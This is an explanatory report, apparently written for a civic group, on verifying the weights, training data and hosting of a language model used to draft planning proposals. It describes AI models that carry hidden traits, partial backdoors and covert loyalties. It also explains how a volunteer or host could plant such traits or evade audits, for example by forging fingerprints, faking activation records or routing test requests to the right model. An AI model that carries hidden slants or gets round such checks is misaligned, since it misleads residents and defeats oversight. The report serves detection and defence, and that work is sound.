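Cloud and colleagues also proved a result about students that share their teacher's starting weights. A simplified version shows the idea. Let Δ be the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On the training prompts, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ, where *J* is a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. One step of gradient descent, of size η, changes the student's weights by

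η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ

The dot product of this change and Δ is η|*J*Δ|², which is never negative. The student's first step therefore can't go against the teacher's change, whatever the prompts are about.

Suppose the teacher's training raised two weights by 0.3 and 0.4, and the output on number prompts is the first weight plus twice the second. The teacher's output is then 1.1 higher than the student's. With η = 0.1, the student's step raises its two weights by 0.11 and 0.22. If the second weight also influences the model's favourite animal, training on numbers alone shifts the student's preference too.

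If the student started from other weights, its outputs would differ from the teacher's for many unrelated reasons, and the argument would no longer apply. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that this fits the original experiments, in which a preference for owls passed between copies of one base model but not, for instance, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the proof describes a step near the shared starting point and doesn't guarantee that later steps keep the same direction. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested this with a small handwritten-digit recognition network that had ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones. The student trained only to match the teacher's spare outputs on pictures of random noise, yet it learned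 to recognize 55% of real digits, where guessing gives 10%. About 78% of its training steps pointed slightly toward better digit recognition. When Kitkana and Arora removed that part of each step, accuracy fell to 10%. This defence works only for someone who already knows which trait to remove.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, investigated what the teacher and student have to share. They trained many students on numbers from animal-loving teachers and counted those whose preference for the animal exceeded that of every control student. For small Pythia models with 160 million parameters, the results were:

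| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median increase among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The same trained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Random initialization only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of training data only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Shared starting weights made the effect much stronger but weren't necessary. However, some of the strongest transfers between different Pythia models required so much training that the student's general language ability suffered. In a second family, OLMo, models that shared only a random initialization had no advantage over models that shared neither initialization nor training data. The danger for the civic group therefore comes mainly from sharing a trained model.

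A published set of Pythia models was said to use different seeds for the initial weights, but Tang and colleagues found that it did not. They retrained two models to make a fair comparison.

### How far the effect reaches

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect is fragile. It disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter, and it was strongest at intermediate ranks. It also depended on the system prompt. One student model named the wolf in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt.

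Feng, Springer and colleagues dispute the claim about adapters because Nief and colleagues used the same learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, for every rank. When each rank had a suitable learning rate, the narrowest adapters acquired the preference most strongly. Training all the weights produced a cat preference only 3% of the time with 25,800 number sequences, but the effect was strong with 500,000. Feng, Springer and colleagues report results at the learning rate that gave the strongest preference in each case, so an ordinary volunteer might see a weaker effect. Still, the group can't treat a small adapter or a large dataset as protection.

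Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation for how a student model acquires simple preferences from its teacher. They found that the teacher's system prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. Undoing the student's shift in that direction removed more than half of the acquired behaviour.

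Dubiński and colleagues show that more complicated behaviour can pass to a student as well. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained a student on number sequences from that teacher. The student answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and 0.0% of those with men's names, so it had partly acquired a backdoor. In this experiment the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens, which an ordinary text file doesn't contain. In another experiment, a student trained only on the text of a teacher's answers to unrelated instructions improved at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%.

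### When everyone generates data from the same base

The civic group's volunteers might use their shared 8-billion-parameter model to write extra training examples, such as summaries of invented council meetings. Subliminal learning is strongest in this situation, because everyone trains adapters on the same trained model. A dishonest volunteer could secretly instruct a copy to favour new car parks and ask it for thousands of examples about library opening hours, and reviewers could read them all without finding any mention of parking.

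These experiments didn't test whether a slant in planning advice would transfer this way. The politician experiment is the closest, but naming a favourite politician is simpler than drafting a proposal. The risk is plausible enough to justify some easy precautions.

The best safeguard is to make generated text reproducible. The volunteer provides the hash of the model used, along with the complete prompts, settings and seed, and a second member generates the text again on the same type of hardware. If the volunteer had used a secret instruction, some of the answers would almost certainly differ.

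Using a model from another family to write the examples reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Feng, Springer and colleagues describe phantom transfer, in which a teacher model with a preference answers ordinary questions and a filter removes every answer that refers to that preference. The preference can still pass to a different model, probably because the prose contains faint clues to it. Text written by people avoids a biased teacher, but a volunteer can still choose which texts to include.

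A method called logit-linear selection shows how much that choice can matter. It works on existing pairs of a better and a worse answer and writes nothing new. For each pair, it measures how much a secret instruction such as "You really love owls" increases a model's preference for the better answer:

*w* = log(*odds with the instruction*) − log(*odds without it*)

The odds are the probability of the better answer divided by the probability of the worse one. If the instruction doubles the odds, *w* is log 2, or about 0.69. Training on the pairs with the highest *w* can give a model the preference, even though every pair is genuine. Reviewers should therefore ask for a simple selection rule, such as all the minutes from 2016 to 2025, and check that the volunteer followed it.

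### An acceptance procedure

The civic group could handle each proposed change in six steps:

1. **Submission.** The volunteer signs a record with the hash of the parent model, the data and its selection rule, and the full recipe, including seeds and software versions. Any text by a model needs the details required to generate it again. The volunteer submits an adapter as a separate file, not already combined with the base.
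2. **Data review.** Another member reads a random sample and repeats the selection or generation of the data.
3. **Rebuild.** A second member trains the adapter from the parent on the same type of GPU and compares hashes. If they differ for no clear reason, the group can discard the submitted file and continue with the second member's version.
4. **Behaviour tests.** The group gives the same prompts to the old and new versions and compares the answers.
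5. **Staged release.** The new version answers a small share of residents at first, while volunteers read its drafts.
6. **Return.** The group keeps the earlier version ready to load, and records which version wrote each draft.

The rebuild protects against a volunteer who lies about the data or recipe. If the data carries a hidden trait, a correct rebuild will reproduce that trait, so the group still needs the behaviour tests.

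Those tests should use the exact system prompt and chat template of the public website, because Nief and colleagues' student models often showed the trait only with a matching prompt. They should include ordinary requests as well as direct questions, because Feng, Springer and colleagues found student models that didn't name the animal when asked for a favourite but mentioned it in everyday answers. The civic group would learn more from having the model draft proposals for 500 complaints than from asking it whether it favours car parks.

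Suppose 35 of the new drafts recommend more parking where the old ones didn't, and ten show the opposite change. If the new adapter had no effect on parking, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 1,000 tests. The change might have an innocent cause, such as minutes from a year when the council discussed little besides parking, but the group should find the cause before going further.

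A staged release catches only common faults. If the website produces 50,000 drafts a year, sending 5% of residents to the new version for two weeks gives about 96 drafts. If none of them is bad, the true rate of bad drafts is probably below about 3%.

If the group later withdraws a version, it also has to trace the text that version generated, which may already be in the training data for the next adapter. The group should remove that text and rebuild any adapter trained on it, even if the text looks harmless.

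## Checking which model answers the public

The hashes of the civic group's files show which files are on the group's disk, but not which model the hosting company has loaded to answer residents. The sixth claim, that this is the model that answers on the website, therefore needs separate checks.

### How a website can depart from the checked files

The host can change the drafts in several ways:

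- It can load another model, for every request or only for some.
- It can quantize the right weights, or compress the intermediate results that the program stores while it writes.
- It can use a different chat template or add a hidden system prompt.
- It can change the sampling settings, which control how the program picks each token from the model's probabilities.
- It can add retrieval, meaning that a program searches a collection of documents and pastes passages into the prompt.

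The main sampling setting is the temperature. Lowering it makes likely tokens even more likely, and at temperature zero the program always picks the likeliest one. If "crossing" has a probability of 80% and "parking" 20% at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes these to about 94% and 6%.

Many departures are engineering choices or mistakes. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, report that a bug in Anthropic's service went unnoticed for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. Even a host that changes nothing may be unable to repeat an answer, because of the same rounding differences that affect training. *DiFR* cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model, given the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero, produced 80 different answers.

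One unexpected draft therefore proves little. Whether a change to the model is dishonest depends on what the host promised. A host can fairly save money by running a quantized copy if it discloses this, but not if the contract specifies the full-precision weights.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Zingg and colleagues point out that users of a closed model can check it only from outside, for example by studying its answers. The civic group has the weights, so it can also run a reference copy to see what the website should produce.

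Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for this comparison. It needs only the text of the answers:

1. The auditor chooses about 25 prompts and collects ten answers to each from the service and ten from the reference copy, with the same settings.
2. For each prompt, a program compares the answers in pairs and measures how often they have the same character in the same position.
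3. It adds the average agreement within each group and subtracts twice the average agreement between the groups.
4. It shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates the result. If fewer than 1% of the shuffled results are as large as the real one, the auditor concludes that the service and the reference copy differ.

Suppose two answers from the same group agree at 12% of positions on average, for either group, and two answers from different groups agree at 9%. The result is 0.12 + 0.12 − 2 × 0.09 = 0.06. If both groups came from the same model, all three averages would be about equal and the result would be close to zero.

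In trials with a false alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against quantized models and models with a hidden watermark in their text. It detected every swap between unrelated models, but only 75% of swaps between the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. A host might make that kind of swap to save money.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses that programs send prompts to) for four Llama models. Using a test with a false alarm rate of 1%, they found that 11 of the 31 differed from the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than $1. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as an entirely different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo.

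Eleven is far more than chance would produce, but the test doesn't show why an endpoint differs. Liang is also a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says that none of the audited companies knew about the research before publication.

### Allowing for honest differences

A strict comparison flags almost every provider. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, compared providers of the same model and found detectable differences in 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute the differences to quantization and to the low-level programs that do the arithmetic.

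The company TokenRhythm Technologies tried to separate such differences from substitution in *API-TAIL* (2026). Its method assumes that an honest setting shifts all the answers a little, while a substitute that handles one request in ten leaves a few very strange answers. The auditor runs every answer through the reference copy and calculates

*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √(Σσ²)

Here *s* is the surprisal of each token, which is higher for less likely tokens. *H* and σ² are the average and variance of the surprisal the reference copy would give at that point. A typical answer scores around 0. The program finds the temperature at which the scores add up to nearly zero, which corrects for shifts that affect the whole batch. It then counts the answers that score above 3. The endpoint fails if the count exceeds a threshold rarely reached in simulations of honest hosts with 16 to 19 different configurations.

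One audit takes 200 requests, less than $0.16 in fees, and two to eight minutes on one GPU. On 26 real endpoints that appeared honest, the false alarm rate was never above 6.9%. When a substitute model answered 10% of requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The test failed completely in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model from the developer's own platform, and doubling the number of requests didn't help.

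TokenRhythm adapted Model Equality Testing and calibrated it to accept the same honest settings. This version detected none of the 10% substitutions in the main comparison, but Gao and colleagues designed the original test for an easier task.

*API-TAIL* treats a default system prompt as legitimate and tries to discount its effect. A hidden instruction to favour car parks would also shift the whole batch, so the test could miss it, which is a serious weakness for the civic group. If the group agrees on the exact system prompt and settings with the host, it can use a stricter test, because any departure from them would no longer be legitimate.

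Repeated audits also produce more false alarms. If each audit had a 6.9% chance of a false alarm, an honest host would have about a 58% chance of failing at least one of 12 monthly audits. The group should repeat a failed audit with new prompts before accusing anyone.

### Identifying the model from its answers

If the website fails, the group may want to know which model actually answered. Zhang and colleagues ask an endpoint for random digits or coin tosses, because models have different habits when they try to be random. A classifier learns these habits from known models and flags answers that look unusual for the promised one. If *α* is the share of flagged answers from the promised model, *q* the share from the substitute and *f* the share from the website, the substitute's share of the traffic is

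(*f* − *α*) / (*q* − *α*)

With *α* = 2%, *q* = 42% and *f* = 14%, the estimate is 30%. When two models differed enough to test, the method caught substitution at this rate 85% of the time, with 1.7% false alarms. Residents rarely ask a planning website for random digits, so a host could recognize the test and send those requests to the right model.

*KBF* (2026) instead uses facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. It detected all 155 model substitutions in its tests and flagged none of the 16 controls in which the model had not been swapped. However, 16 controls are too few to rule out a false alarm rate as high as 17%.

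Audits of shadow APIs, unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, have found the most blatant cases. Zhang and colleagues report that about 45.8% of the endpoints in one audit failed a fingerprint check, and that one service sold as GPT-5 had the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a much smaller model. These figures are weak evidence about ordinary hosting companies under contract. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied Model Equality Testing to three shadow APIs, warns that passing the test doesn't guarantee faithful service, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

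Fingerprints are less reliable for telling closely related models apart. In *DISTDNA*, Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 80 answers per test and tried to identify the right model among 115. Choosing the model with the nearest stored fingerprint was correct 81% of the time, and a trained classifier was correct 90% of the time. Every tested model was on the list, which a real auditor can't assume. In a separate test, a filter designed to accept 95% of known models also accepted 52% of unknown ones. They also found that lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 changed a fingerprint slightly more than switching to another model in the same family typically did.

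Some fingerprints are designed to still match after a model is compressed. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compares models' most likely next tokens on 250 prompts. A 4-bit copy had a similarity of 0.82 to 0.85 with its original, while the most similar pair of different models reached 0.81. The method helps an auditor recognize a compressed model's family, but it is a poor way to check whether the host has compressed the model.

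A determined host might also forge a fingerprint. Zhang and colleagues mention GhostPrint, which shows that someone can fine-tune a weaker model to pass as another in such audits.

### Records that the host can keep

A cooperative host can make checking much more precise by keeping a record as the model writes each answer. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the host's program saves the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the last layer after every 32 tokens, encoded in 258 bytes. The verifier runs the prompt and the finished answer through a reference copy of the model and checks whether the same large activations appear. The check tolerates small rounding differences because large activations are less sensitive to them.

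A draft of 640 tokens needs about 5 kilobytes of records, so 50,000 drafts a year need roughly 260 megabytes. Checking a draft is faster than generating it because the verifier can process all the tokens at once. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), the volunteer training project that used these records, reports that checking was up to 100 times faster.

In Ong and colleagues' experiments, the check caught every change of model and every hidden system prompt they tried, with no false alarms. One hidden prompt told the model to avoid talking about homelessness and poverty. Even in the closest match, 74 of the 128 numbers differed substantially in size, and the limit was 38. The check also caught a three-word instruction to praise tacos. Ong and colleagues expect subtler prompt changes and slight fine-tuning to be harder to detect. 8-bit weights were difficult to tell from 16-bit ones.

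A host can also get around the records by writing the text with a cheap model, or by hand, and then running it through the correct model to produce valid records. This costs less than writing with the correct model. The records prove that the correct model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it.

Karvonen and colleagues close this gap by checking how the program picked each token. Many programs add a random number to each token's score and choose the highest total:

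*score* + *temperature* × *random number*

A verifier who knows the seed can repeat the choice. Suppose the scores of "crossing" and "parking" are 2.0 and 1.7, the random numbers are 0.1 and 0.5, and the temperature is 1. Adding each score to its random number gives totals of 2.1 and 2.2, so the program should write "parking". If quantization lowers the score of "parking" to 1.5, its total falls to 2.0 and the host's program writes "crossing". The verifier records a difference of 0.1, the gap between the two totals in the reference copy.

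With honest hosts, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method needed only 300 tokens, about half a page of text, to distinguish 4-bit models from the originals almost perfectly. Detecting compressed intermediate results took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The host does no extra computation, but it must accept a seed for each request and disclose how its program picks tokens. Differences between the host's and the verifier's hardware can hide small changes, such as a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0.

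At temperature zero, the verifier doesn't need a seed. Karvonen and colleagues used this setting in November 2025 to audit five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B, sending each 2,000 prompts. Groq and Silicon Flow matched the number formats they advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template and system prompt, which probably explained much of the difference. A dishonest host could pass such an audit by using the right model only for requests at temperature zero.

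Deterministic inference makes the check even simpler. Like RepOps in training, the software fixes the order of additions. This order stays the same however many requests arrive at once, so the verifier can repeat a draft exactly. The verifier needs the same type of processor and the same program as the service, and the service usually runs somewhat slower.

The group should choose which drafts to check only after the host has delivered them, as in an audit of training segments. If another model wrote 5% of the drafts and each check were conclusive, checking 60 randomly chosen drafts would catch at least one of that model's drafts about 95% of the time.

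### Answers from protected hardware

A host can also run the model on the kind of protected hardware that supports attested training. The signed report should then cover the program, weights, system prompt, and chat template. A visitor's browser or a small program can check the report before the visitor sends a complaint.

The encrypted connection has to end inside the protected area, or the host could show a valid report from one machine and answer from another. If the connection is set up properly, the report covers every draft instead of a sample, which is why some researchers recommend trusted hardware when substitution is too rare for outside tests to detect. The host needs suitable processors, and the group again has to trust their manufacturer. The report covers documents that a separate search program adds to the prompt only if that program also runs in the protected area.

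### Why the deployed version is the one to test

Egashira and colleagues showed in 2024 that a quantized model can behave harmfully even when the original doesn't. The civic group's tests of its 16 GB model therefore don't establish that a host's quantized 4 GB copy is safe.

If the host needs a smaller model, the group should make the quantized copy itself, test that exact file, give it to the host, and use it as the reference copy. Comparing the website with the 16-bit original would flag a change that the group had approved.

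### What a volunteer can check in an afternoon

The civic group could require the host to publish:

- the hash and number format of the weights it loads
- the complete system prompt and chat template
- the sampling settings, software version and type of processor
- the documents available for retrieval
- a dated list of changes to any of these

The host should also attach to each draft its seed and the passages that the search program added. Without those passages, a volunteer can't reconstruct the prompt, and even an honest host's draft will fail the check.

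A volunteer first compares the published details with the version that the group approved, which takes a few minutes. The volunteer then submits 20 invented complaints through the public website, written the way residents write, and saves the drafts it returns. Some complaints should go in at the busiest time of day, because a host may try to save money only when traffic is heavy. Finally, the volunteer rents a suitable GPU for an hour and replays the drafts with their seeds.

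Twenty drafts of 500 tokens each contain 10,000 tokens, more than enough to detect a 4-bit copy if the host always uses it. The volunteer should also examine each draft separately, since an average can hide one draft from another model. If another model writes 10% of the drafts, the sample has an 88% chance of including at least one of them. If it writes 1%, the chance is only 18%.

If the host doesn't provide seeds, the volunteer can collect 250 answers with a small script and use Model Equality Testing, though this is much less likely than a replay to detect occasional substitution. Where seeds are available, residents could help by forwarding their own drafts and seeds. Private details would be removed from both the complaint and the draft only after the replay. The host would have no reason to suspect that the residents' requests were tests.

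## How untrustworthy weights could distort policy suggestions

Even if the website runs the exact version the civic group approved, the model may favour some policies over others. It can do this without writing anything false, through what it leaves out, what it groups together and what it puts first.

Suppose the town council asks residents what to do with the market square, which is now a car park with 60 spaces. It receives 200 submissions: 90 people want to keep the parking, 70 want trees and benches, and 40 want a weekly market. The council uses the civic group's model to process them. A slant can affect the result at five points:

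1. Grouping: with three groups, parking comes first with 90 submissions. If the model combines the trees and the market as "other uses of the square", that group has 110 and parking comes second. Both counts are correct.
2. Summarizing: of the 90 people who want parking, 35 add that they would accept fewer spaces if the disabled bays stayed. A summary that omits this makes a compromise look less popular than it is.
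3. Drafting options: the model suggests keeping all 60 spaces, keeping 50 and adding planters, or building a larger car park nearby. All three are workable, but the council never sees a plan with ten disabled bays, trees and a market.
4. Ranking: the model scores parking 8 for cost, 7 for access and 3 for air quality, and scores trees 4, 6 and 9. Trees win by 19 to 18. If the model counts cost twice, parking wins by 26 to 23.
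5. Answering questions: a resident asks how the shops would manage without parking. The model quotes two shopkeepers who fear losing customers and leaves out three who expect to gain some.

Small biases also compound over several steps. If the model has a 10% chance of dropping the weekly market idea at each of five steps, the idea remains at the end only 59% of the time.

### The Habermas Machine

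In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested the Habermas Machine, a system that drafts and ranks statements for a group to agree on. About five people each write their opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second predicts how each person would rank them. The system uses these predicted rankings to run a simulated election. The participants then rank the leading statements themselves and criticize the winner, and the system revises it.

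The election rule prevents nearly identical statements from splitting the vote, but it doesn't protect against slanted weights. The first model might never draft the statement the group would have liked best. The second might wrongly predict people's preferences. If three of five people prefer statement X to statement Y, one wrong prediction makes Y the winner. The participants' own ranking can correct such an error only if the program shows them both statements.

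In experiments with 5,734 people in the UK, participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were randomly chosen participants rather than professionals, and they received instructions and the promise of a bonus. The system's statements were also longer, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters saw no significant difference in how fairly the two kinds of statement summarized the opinions, or in whether they included the minority's view.

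Groups were less divided after using the system, but not after just exchanging opinions. Tessler and colleagues report that bias in the AI didn't cause these shifts. However, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the system weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion at first, but gave minority views too much weight after processing the criticisms.

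The researchers disclosed that both models were fine-tuned from Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model, and published their questions and data. Google DeepMind has not released Chinchilla's weights, so outsiders can't compare them with other models' weights or scan them for backdoors. According to the 2026 paper, developers could also build such a system from ordinary chatbots. In that case, a chatbot update could change the statements even if the election rule stayed the same.

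*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes two critics' objections to the design itself. Volpe argues that aiming for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation. Palomo Hernández argues that the system's target, training data and method of combining opinions all contain a view of what deliberation is for. These objections would apply even if nobody had tampered with the weights. *Habermolt* (2026) goes further by having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, so that participants don't have to read and write throughout the discussion. A slanted model could then misstate what a person wants before the discussion begins.

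### Consult, the UK government's sorting tool

The UK government already uses a language model to group responses to public consultations. The government runs around 600 consultations a year, some with more than 100,000 responses. The Incubator for AI, a government team, built the tool, which is called Consult. The model suggests themes for each question, officials edit the list, and the model assigns each response to one or more themes.

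In May 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) disclosed in a public record, DSIT's *Consult*, that the model was GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model that ran on Microsoft's Azure service without further training. DSIT listed bias and opacity among the risks, and the team published the code that sends instructions to the model. However, the record gives only the version of the programming interface, dated 1 February 2024, and not the version of the model. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, so this date can't identify its weights. With an open model such as Apertus 1.5, DSIT could have published a hash of the weights, and anyone with the responses could have repeated the sorting.

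The largest evaluation, Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), used a consultation on disability benefits. It measured agreement with the F1 score:

*F1* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Here *P* is the share of the tool's themes that the reviewer also chose, and *R* is the share of the reviewer's themes that the tool also chose. If the tool chooses theme A and the reviewer chooses A and C, *P* is 1, *R* is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.67.

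The evaluation covered 87,738 responses and 125 reviewers. Consult scored 0.816 against a single reviewer, compared with 0.710 for two reviewers against each other. The team concluded that Consult was at least as good as a human process.

This comparison favours Consult, because reviewers saw its themes first and changed those they disagreed with. Suppose Consult assigns A and B, one reviewer adds C and the other removes B. Each reviewer then differs from Consult by one theme and from the other reviewer by two. In an earlier, much smaller test, two advisers labelled responses themselves and agreed with a senior adviser on 70% to 73% of themes. Consult agreed with the senior adviser on 62%.

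The Department for Transport has a similar tool, which has analysed about 200,000 responses. The department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports an F1 score of 0.75 when the tool was compared with people who had sorted the responses independently, and 0.93 when it was compared with people who had corrected its work. The gap suggests that reviewers defer to the tool, though it doesn't measure exactly how much, because the two tests used different questions. Without human help, the tool also missed about a quarter of the themes that people had found.

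None of these averages would reveal a narrow slant. If Consult scored zero on responses that criticized a certain company, and those made up one response in 200, its average would fall only from 0.816 to 0.812. In the benefits evaluation, reviewers' corrections changed a theme's rank by half a place on average, but the calculation left out themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses. On a question with 5,000 responses, that could exclude a concern raised by 200 people.

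The only bias test in the benefits evaluation compared people with and without disabilities, and it found practically no difference. The Department for Transport found no systematic difference between the demographic groups it compared. Neither result shows whether a tool treats supporters and opponents of a policy alike.

According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, Consult also sorted over 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240. The government says this sped up its decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator, but that doesn't show that the tool changed the decision.

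In a 2025 press release, the UK government said it would soon use the Consult tool on major consultations without officials reading every response, though they would still review the themes. The tool isn't in general use yet. Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* describes tests on a small number of live consultations and a plan for wider use in 2027.

### Whose views go missing

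Ordinary models can leave out some opinions when they summarize a large number of them. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 opinions from people in the US on ten questions and had 18 models summarize them. A separate model, trained on 3,600 human judgments, then scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each person's opinion.

The researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two of the questions and asked people whether they thought their view differed from that of most Americans. Every model was worse at representing the people who said yes. The gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI changes people's lives. When the researchers instead used a program to identify unusual opinions, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. Randomly chosen groups of the same size differed by only 0.001 to 0.002.

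The gaps are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the scoring model may exaggerate them. Its scores correlated only moderately with human judgments (about 0.48), and it might score unusual opinions too low simply because it interprets them less accurately. A short summary also has to give less space to rare views, so a gap isn't always unfair.

The comparison included open models from two Chinese companies, Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek, which didn't stand apart as a group. Qwen3-32B ranked fifth of the 18 models, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, mainly because people would probably judge its summaries neutral. All 18 models' neutrality scores were within about 0.02 of one another.

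This is reassuring about ordinary summaries, but it provides little evidence about political differences between open models. The questions covered subjects such as tariffs and tipping, and only people in the US answered them. A model that avoids criticizing a particular government would have had little occasion to show it. A model may also give different political answers in different languages, because it learned each language from different texts. So a town in another country can't infer from good results on American questions how the same model will handle its own disputes.

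If residents use a model to write their submissions, it can also remove opinions before the council receives them. *DOCKET* (2026) compared comments written by people and by models on proposed US regulations, which are open to public comment before an agency decides. About 60% of the claims in the models' comments concerned procedure, compared with 16% in people's comments. Only 0.8% of the models' claims described personal experience.

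In the market square consultation, a wheelchair user might ask a chatbot to write her submission. She could then send the council a paragraph about the timetable for the decision that doesn't mention the afternoon when she couldn't reach the pharmacy. Even an accurate summary by the council's own model would then leave out her main point.

### Experiments on influence

A slanted text matters only if it affects what people decide. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested this with real money. In the larger of two studies, 225 groups of three discussed how to divide donations among three charities. Each group held three five-minute discussions, each about different charities. In one, the group talked without a model. In another, a model summarized the discussion, and in a third, it asked questions when it detected a problem such as premature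 agreement.

The model didn't significantly increase agreement. There was little room for improvement, since the typical group already scored about 91 out of 100 after its first discussion. The model also didn't make participation more equal, although many people said they preferred it because it made sure everyone was heard.

The model did change where some of the money went. The Global Fund for Women's share was 5.5 percentage points lower when the model asked questions and 3.8 points lower when it summarized than in groups that talked without it. Parisi and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis in advance, and nine charities and two kinds of model gave 18 chances for a difference to appear by luck. But both p-values were below 0.001, so chance is an unlikely explanation even after allowing for 18 comparisons.

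Nobody had instructed the model to favour a charity. The researchers suspect from the transcripts that it often repeated one participant's unusual proposal, which made the proposal seem more legitimate and gave the others a number to start from. The same could happen in a discussion of the market square if the model kept repeating one resident's suggestion of 50 spaces.

A model can influence a group without chairing it. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) placed AI agents in groups as ordinary participants and found that they shifted the consensus. The outcome didn't move steadily in one direction as the share of agents grew, so doubling their number wouldn't necessarily double their influence.

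*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) examined a button on the social network X that asks the Grok model to explain a post. On posts about abortion, the explanations leaned towards the pro-life side. The researchers traced the lean to one part of the instructions that X gave the model, so a check of the weights alone wouldn't have found it. Their simulations suggest that a social network can amplify such a bias, but the researchers didn't measure how much the explanations changed users' opinions.

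None of this research measured effects on policies adopted by a public body. A council decision usually takes months and involves officials, opponents and journalists who may notice a missing option, so a slant could have less effect than in a five-minute discussion. It could also have more, because one model may process every submission. A shift of a few percentage points would move some money in every budget, but would change a yes-or-no vote only if it was close.

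### Four sources of slant

A recommendation for more parking may have different causes, and the right response depends on the cause:

| Source | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed values | The association of car-park operators states openly that it trained its model to promote parking | Decide whether the values suit the task, and tell residents about them |
| Unintended bias | The training texts contain many more complaints about parking than about air quality | Measure the bias, reduce it and check again |
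| Imposed censorship | A government forbids the developer's models to criticize its transport policy | Use another model for the affected subjects |
| Covert loyalty | The association hides its training aim and releases the model as neutral | Stop using the weights, preserve them as evidence and review earlier drafts |

Disclosed values are the easiest to deal with because people can argue about them. One example is the Habermas Machine's aim of finding common ground. A council could reasonably want that in a dispute about benches, but not in one where a small group's legal rights are at stake.

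A language model can be biased without anyone intending it. The developer may welcome reports of such bias, but it can still be hard to remove. Zingg and colleagues point out that developers have no simple and robust way to patch a language model as they would patch ordinary software.

Censorship may leave visible signs, such as a refusal, but a model can also avoid a subject by answering vaguely. The developer may be unable to change this behavior even if it wants to. The avoidance may also remain after the civic group fine-tunes such a model on council minutes.

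More measurement isn't enough when a model has a covert loyalty. A developer that hid its aim once has given users reason to doubt its other claims, including its training records. If the group corrects only the answers about parking, similar behaviour may remain on other subjects.

The group often can't tell from the model's answers which of these causes is responsible. In the X audit, the researchers found the instruction that caused the lean, but this doesn't show whether anyone intended the effect. Provenance can narrow the possibilities. If a slant is absent from the parent model but appears after one volunteer's adapter is added, the group knows to examine that adapter. A slant in the parent could have come from its developer, its training data or another model whose answers it was trained on.

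### Ordinary bias and sabotage

A civic group should arguably worry mainly about ordinary bias. Researchers have measured it in summaries, comments and group discussions, with models that nobody is known to have sabotaged. It needs no attacker, so it can affect every consultation. By contrast, the altered weights of PoisonGPT were only a demonstration, unrelated to policy advice.

Sabotage can still do more damage per case than ordinary bias, because an attacker can choose the most valuable decision to distort, while ordinary bias falls on whatever subjects the training happened to affect. The attacker can also use a trigger, so that the slant never appears in the group's tests. Zingg and colleagues note that a malicious developer has to preserve the model's apparent behaviour and avoid obviously harmful answers. A slight preference for one contractor would do both, and the developer could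 call it ordinary bias if anyone noticed.

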